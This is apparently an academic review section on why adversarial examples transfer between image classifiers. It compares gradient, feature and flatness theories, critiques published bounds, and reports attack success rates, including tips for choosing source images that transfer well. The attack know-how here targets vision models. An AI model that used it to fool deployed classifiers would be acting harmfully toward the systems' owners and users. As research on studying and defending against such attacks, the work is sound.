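The simplest explanation for transfer is that networks trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between labels, so an image pushed across one network's boundary also crosses the other's. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) moved images in a chosen direction until each of two models changed the label it assigned. On average, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the original image.

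The theory that models learn similar decision boundaries fits the success of untargeted attacks on ordinary networks. It also fits the difficulty of targeted attacks, since Liu and colleagues found that networks agree on the region around the true label but not on the labels further out. However, saying that models make the same mistakes because they have the same boundaries comes close to restating that attacks transfer. The theory doesn't explain why training would give models the same boundaries, or predict what adversarial training will do.

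A more precise explanation relies on gradients. Suppose the attacker moves the image a distance r along the surrogate's gradient. Let g be the length of the victim's gradient and θ the angle between the two gradients. If the victim's gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, then

r·g·cos θ − βr²/2 ≤ rise in the victim's loss ≤ r·g·cos θ + βr²/2

With r = 0.5, g = 10 and cos θ = 0.2, the estimate rg cos θ is 1. For a smooth victim with β = 1, the true rise is between 0.875 and 1.125. With β = 20, it could be between −1.5 and 3.5, so the angle is almost useless for predicting it.

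Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, measured these angles for many pairs of models and found that attacks transferred better when the gradients were better aligned. Attacks from surrogates with smoother losses also transferred better.

*TRS* (2021) derives upper and lower bounds on transfer from the alignment of models' gradients and the smoothness of their losses, and uses these bounds for defence. It trains a group of models to have different gradients and smooth losses, so that an image that fools one is less likely to fool the rest. The defence needs smoothness, even though smoothness also helps attackers, because the inequality shows that misaligned gradients only limit transfer reliably if the loss is smooth.

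*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) uses the same two properties to explain why slightly robust surrogates work well. Mild adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother, but more of it makes the surrogate's gradients less similar to those of ordinary victims. Other training choices also affect transfer. At the largest of three budgets, images from an ordinarily trained surrogate fooled DenseNet-121 81.4% of the time, compared with 18.3% for a surrogate trained with heavy use of CutMix, which pastes pieces of one picture into another.

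The gradient theory correctly predicts that robust victim models are hard to fool, because adversarial training shrinks the victim's gradient, g. The theory is less helpful for targeted attacks, which take hundreds of steps and end far from the points where the angle between the surrogate's and victim's gradients has been measured.

The third theory looks at how many harmful directions there are. Suppose a victim changes its label once its loss rises by γ, while the best direction raises it by r·g. If the loss is linear, Pythagoras' theorem allows at most

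(r·g / γ)²

perpendicular directions that each raise the loss by γ. If the best direction does five times as much as necessary, there can be 25 of them. Tramèr and colleagues estimated about 25 such dimensions on handwritten digits, and two different models shared a significant part of them.

The formula also gives the right trends. Halving the victim's gradient cuts the number of directions to a quarter, as does choosing a target label that needs twice the rise. But two random sets of 25 directions would hardly overlap in a space with 784 dimensions, let alone 150,528, so something else must make the models share directions.

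### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed what that something is in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Their main experiment went as follows:

1. Take a training photograph from CIFAR-10, such as a dog, and pick another label at random, such as "cat".
2. Alter the photograph slightly until an ordinary network calls it a cat.
3. Store the altered photograph under the label "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
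4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

Nearly every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person, yet the new network labelled about 63% of the real test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so every dog was labelled "frog". Anyone who learned from the visible content would then get the test photographs wrong, but the network still got about 44% right.

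The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that are associated with cats in ordinary photographs, although people don't notice them. Networks that learn from similar photographs learn many of the same patterns, so an attacker can fool them all by adding one to an image. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues' images fooled a second network trained on none of the same images as the first.

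The theory also fits results on targeted attacks and robust victims. If an attack adds the patterns of a chosen class to an image, any network that uses those patterns should assign the image to that class. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore the fragile patterns, so ordinary surrogates should fail against robust victims and robust surrogates should do better. Springer, Djilani, Fenaux and their colleagues all found results of this kind.

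The feature theory doesn't cover every adversarial example. In a reply published in 2019, Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial images that did not transfer, and a network trained on them with their wrong labels learned nothing useful about real photographs. Some perturbations evidently exploit a fault in one network. But the feature theory has the best support of the four as an explanation of the examples that do transfer. It is also compatible with the other three, since networks that use the same patterns will have partly aligned gradients and share some harmful directions.

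### How well the theories were tested

Djilani and colleagues complain that researchers tested these theories with large budgets, small models and weak defences. Five of the ten tests they list included no defended victim.

The complaint applies to some theories much more than to others. The evidence they list for gradient similarity comes from MNIST digits, FGSM and simple networks without defences. For shared directions they again list MNIST, with a perturbation of length 4, or about 36/255 per pixel if spread evenly over the 784 pixels. The feature theory, by contrast, has been tested on ImageNet, against victims that included adversarially trained models. That test used a perturbation of length 3, which is about 2/255 per value if spread evenly, a stricter limit than the 4/255 that Djilani and colleagues recommend.

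They also ran attacks that they associate with the various theories, and these did badly on robust models. This is weak evidence against the theories, because the associations are loose and because the gradient and feature theories both predict that images from an ordinary surrogate will fail on a robust victim. Examples of the loose associations are variance tuning with gradient similarity and LGV with shared directions.

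Djilani and colleagues write that they don't intend to challenge all of the earlier work, which often used the best protocols of its time. The weak tests mostly leave uncertain how much each factor matters for large modern networks at small budgets. Another theory, that simpler surrogates transfer better, conflicts more directly with the evidence, because Mao and colleagues found no reliable advantage for simpler surrogates on commercial services.

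### Whether flat regions cause transfer

Many strong attacks search for images where the surrogate's loss is high and stays high nearby. Flatness alone can't be enough; the attack must also keep the loss high, as *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* points out. An unaltered image that the surrogate labels with near certainty usually lies in a flat region too, but it isn't adversarial.

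Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, argue that even a flat image with a high loss may transfer badly. Let D be the victim's loss minus the surrogate's loss on the same image, δ the perturbation and p the surrogate's probability for the true label. For small δ, and averaging over images, they prove that

D(x + δ)² ≤ M + (1 + C) · |δ|² · |∇log p(x + δ)|² + 2 · |δ|² · Σᵢ |∂²log p(x + δ) / ∂xᵢ²|

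where M = D(x)² + C · |δ|² · |∇D(x)|² and C is at most 1. M measures how much the two models differ on the original image. The second term measures how steep the surrogate's loss is at the altered image, and the third how fast that steepness changes, which is the curvature. An attack that only reduces the steepness could leave the curvature high.

They illustrate this with the function sin(x²). At x ≈ 1.25 its slope is zero but its curvature is about 6.3. At x ≈ 0.81 the slope is about 1.3 and the curvature is zero, so the sum of slope and curvature is much smaller there, even though the curve isn't flat.

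The proof assumes, among other things, that the surrogate's layers are linear maps followed by ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. It also assumes that the victim's loss on the altered image is no higher than the surrogate's.

The theorem shows only that flatness doesn't guarantee transfer. Flatness may still help, because an upper bound can be large when the true gap is small. The restriction to small δ is also a serious weakness, because the bound multiplies both the steepness and the curvature by |δ|², which can reach about 593 on a 224 by 224 image with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

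The assumption about the surrogate's layers causes a further problem. Such a network's scores are straight-line functions of the pixels, except at the points where a ReLU unit switches on or off. All the remaining curvature comes from converting scores into probabilities. With two labels, the sum of second derivatives divided by the squared gradient is then

p / (1 − p)

Once the attack has lowered the surrogate's probability for the true label to 1%, this ratio is about 0.01, so the curvature term adds very little to the steepness term in the cases that matter to an attacker. Roughly the same should hold with many labels if the surrogate is nearly certain of one wrong label.

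Fan and colleagues also state that the victim's squared loss is at least |surrogate's squared loss − K|, where K is the right-hand side of their first bound. This can't be right as printed. With a surrogate loss of 2 and K = 100, it would guarantee a victim loss of at least 9.8, even though they assume that the victim's loss is no higher than the surrogate's. Their first bound does imply that the victim's average loss is at least the surrogate's average loss minus √K, which still supports the general idea of keeping K small.

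Part of the dispute is about what "flat" means. RAP looks at the worst loss anywhere in a neighbourhood, and by that measure the peak of sin(x²) at 1.25 isn't flat, because the curve drops quickly on both sides. Fan and colleagues' own attack, TPA, also looks for a flat neighbourhood. It maximises

L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · average of |∇L(f(x + δ + Δ), y)| over random points Δ

In effect, their remedy for attacks that rely on flatness is to measure flatness over a wider area.

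In tests on 10,000 random ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255, TPA images made on a ResNet-50 fooled ViT 93.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% for BSR and 62.6% for RAP. TPA also did best in the targeted comparison, with 13.4% on ViT against 9.7% for the next-best attack. But the main comparisons leave out PGN, the closest rival, which also penalises gradients. The paper also doesn't compare images that differ only in flatness, so the results show that TPA is a strong attack but don't test the theorem's claim.

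The nearest thing to a reply comes from the group that introduced RAP. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, treat the surrogates and the victims as samples from two populations of models. They bound the attack's average rate of failure on the victims by the sum of

- its failure on the surrogates the attacker has
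- the sharpness, meaning how much that failure can grow within a small neighbourhood of the image
- a measure of how differently the two populations react to adversarial images
- a constant that depends on how well the attack does on the surrogates
- a statistical error for having only a limited number of surrogates.

Flatness does help in this bound, because it reduces the sharpness. But Zheng, Wu and colleagues agree that it is "insufficient to guarantee high transferability" if the surrogates react differently from the victims, so the two groups disagree less than their framing suggests.

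The new bound is hard to use for prediction. The attacker can't measure the difference between the populations because the victims are unknown. The statistical error grows with the number of pixel values and shrinks only slowly with more surrogates. With the paper's 200 surrogates and images of 299 by 299 pixels, keeping this error below 1 (a failure rate of 100%) requires a fairly large neighbourhood, which tends to increase the sharpness.

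The experiments at 4/255 are more informative. Every attack in the table used five surrogate networks except DRAP, the paper's own method, which used 200 versions of those five. The figures are averages over undefended convolutional networks.

| Attack | What it looks for | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | High loss only | 40.4% |
| RAP | High worst-case loss nearby | 45.2% |
| TPA | Low average steepness nearby | 51.2% |
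| PGN | Low steepness nearby | 66.1% |
| DRAP | High worst-case loss nearby, on many surrogates | 80.3% |
| SIA | High loss on transformed images | 82.9% |

TPA does worse than PGN here, although Fan and colleagues' theory was supposed to improve on such attacks. The settings may not suit TPA, which was designed for a budget four times as large. RAP barely beats plain I-FGSM, and the best attack in the table doesn't aim for flatness. DRAP's lead over RAP may come more from the extra surrogates than from flatness, though Zheng, Wu and colleagues report that both contribute.

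*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* takes a third position. It argues that attacks like PGN can settle on a flat spot surrounded by sharp changes, and it combines two measures taken over a neighbourhood of radius ξ:

Ψ₀ = the largest increase in the attack's loss within the neighbourhood

Ψ₁ = ξ times the steepest gradient within the neighbourhood

The attack's loss is the negative of the classifier's, so a lower loss is better for the attacker. The theory shows that moving within the neighbourhood raises this loss by at most a weighted average of Ψ₀ and Ψ₁. But Ψ₀ alone already bounds the rise by definition. Ψ₁ can't be smaller than Ψ₀, because a loss can't rise by more than the distance times the steepest slope, so including Ψ₁ only loosens the bound. Deceptive flat spots may still be a problem in practice, since attacks check a few sampled points and can miss a sharp change between them.

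All three groups accept that flatness may help, but none shows how much. A test could compare altered images that have the same surrogate loss but different flatness, using the same amount of compute for each. Until someone runs this test, we can't rule out that flatness-seeking attacks succeed largely because they average gradients over nearby points, as many other attacks do.

### Telling which images will transfer

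*Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) examined which photographs are easiest for an attacker who can choose among several. It tested 19,025 correctly labelled ImageNet images on all 42 ordered pairs of seven networks, with a large perturbation budget of 38/255 for PGD.

Transfer success varied widely between images. Altered versions of 3,445 images never transferred, while about 1,213 images produced more than 25 successful transfers each. Even without an attack, 9,392 of the images (49%) were mislabeled by at least one network after random noise or a change in contrast.

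They found a simple warning sign in the network's probabilities for the unaltered image:

Q = second-highest probability ÷ highest probability

An image with Q near 1 is nearly tied between two labels. Q had a correlation of 0.52 with the number of successful transfers, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variation, which is enough to be useful. For PGD images made on one vision transformer and tested on a larger one, the average success rate was 27.5% for the tenth of images with the lowest Q and 72.8% for the tenth with the highest. An attacker could calculate Q on a surrogate without querying the victim model. But an attacker who has to alter one particular photograph learns only whether it is likely to be difficult.

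Ozbulak and colleagues also warn that the choice of test images can change a result by up to 12.5 percentage points. They drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 images each, and the success rate for that pair of transformers ranged from 38.7% to 51.2%. Chance alone explains this range, because the highest and lowest of 10,000 results will each be about four standard errors (of 1.6 points) from the average. Two random samples would usually differ by only a few points. A researcher who selected images by some rule related to Q could distort the result far more.

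### Telling which models an image will fool

Measures of similarity between models are less useful to an attacker. Gu and colleagues describe two. The first, the ratio from the toy case with three pixel values, requires full access to the victim. The second compares the directions in which the surrogate's and the victim's outputs move under the same perturbation. It scales each movement to length 1, takes the outer product of the two vectors, averages the resulting matrix over many images and measures the overall size of the average.

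The second measure requires only the victim's outputs, but the attacker gets those only after sending the images. The score can also be low even when transfer is perfect. If the victim were an exact copy of the surrogate and the outputs moved equally often in ten perpendicular directions, the score would be 1/√10, or about 0.32.

Fan and colleagues suggest an easier criterion. They infer from their bound that, for attacks to transfer, a surrogate only needs to give predictions close to the victim's on unaltered images, whatever its design or training data. Results on defended models contradict this. Ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers agree on most unaltered photographs, yet adversarial images made on ordinary classifiers rarely fool adversarially trained ones at 4/255. The bound also includes the difference between the models' gradients, but Fan and colleagues assume this is small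 when the predictions are similar.

Rougher rules predict transfer better. Using a surrogate with the same kind of defence as the victim, or one from the same model family, usually helps, and a victim's accuracy under AutoAttack is a good guide to how well it will resist transferred examples. These rules predict average success over many images, and they require the attacker to know or guess something about the victim.

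### Guarantees from theory

CORTA, the attack by Li and colleagues, comes with what they call a certified lower bound. The attack's changes to the surrogate's weights and features stand for a set U of plausible victims. The aim is roughly to

maximise, over x′ within the budget, the lowest loss L(g(x′), y) for any model g in U

Nobody can check every model in U, so CORTA uses two approximations. It penalises images for which small changes to the surrogate's weights would greatly change its scores, and it samples random mixtures of features. The lower bound connects these approximations to the full objective.

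That guarantee covers the set of imagined victims. It applies to a real victim only if that model behaves like a member of U, which an attacker without access can't verify. Any theory needs some assumption of this kind, because for any altered image, a classifier's owner could have trained it to label that image correctly.

CORTA's reported gain of 19.1 percentage points doesn't show that the guarantee holds widely either. Li and colleagues obtained that gain on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, by transferring adversarial examples between one pair of models, from a ResNet-18 to a Swin-B.

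An attacker can better predict whether an altered image will transfer by testing it on several other classifiers that they own but did not use to make it. How reliable this prediction is depends on how closely the target classifier resembles those classifiers.
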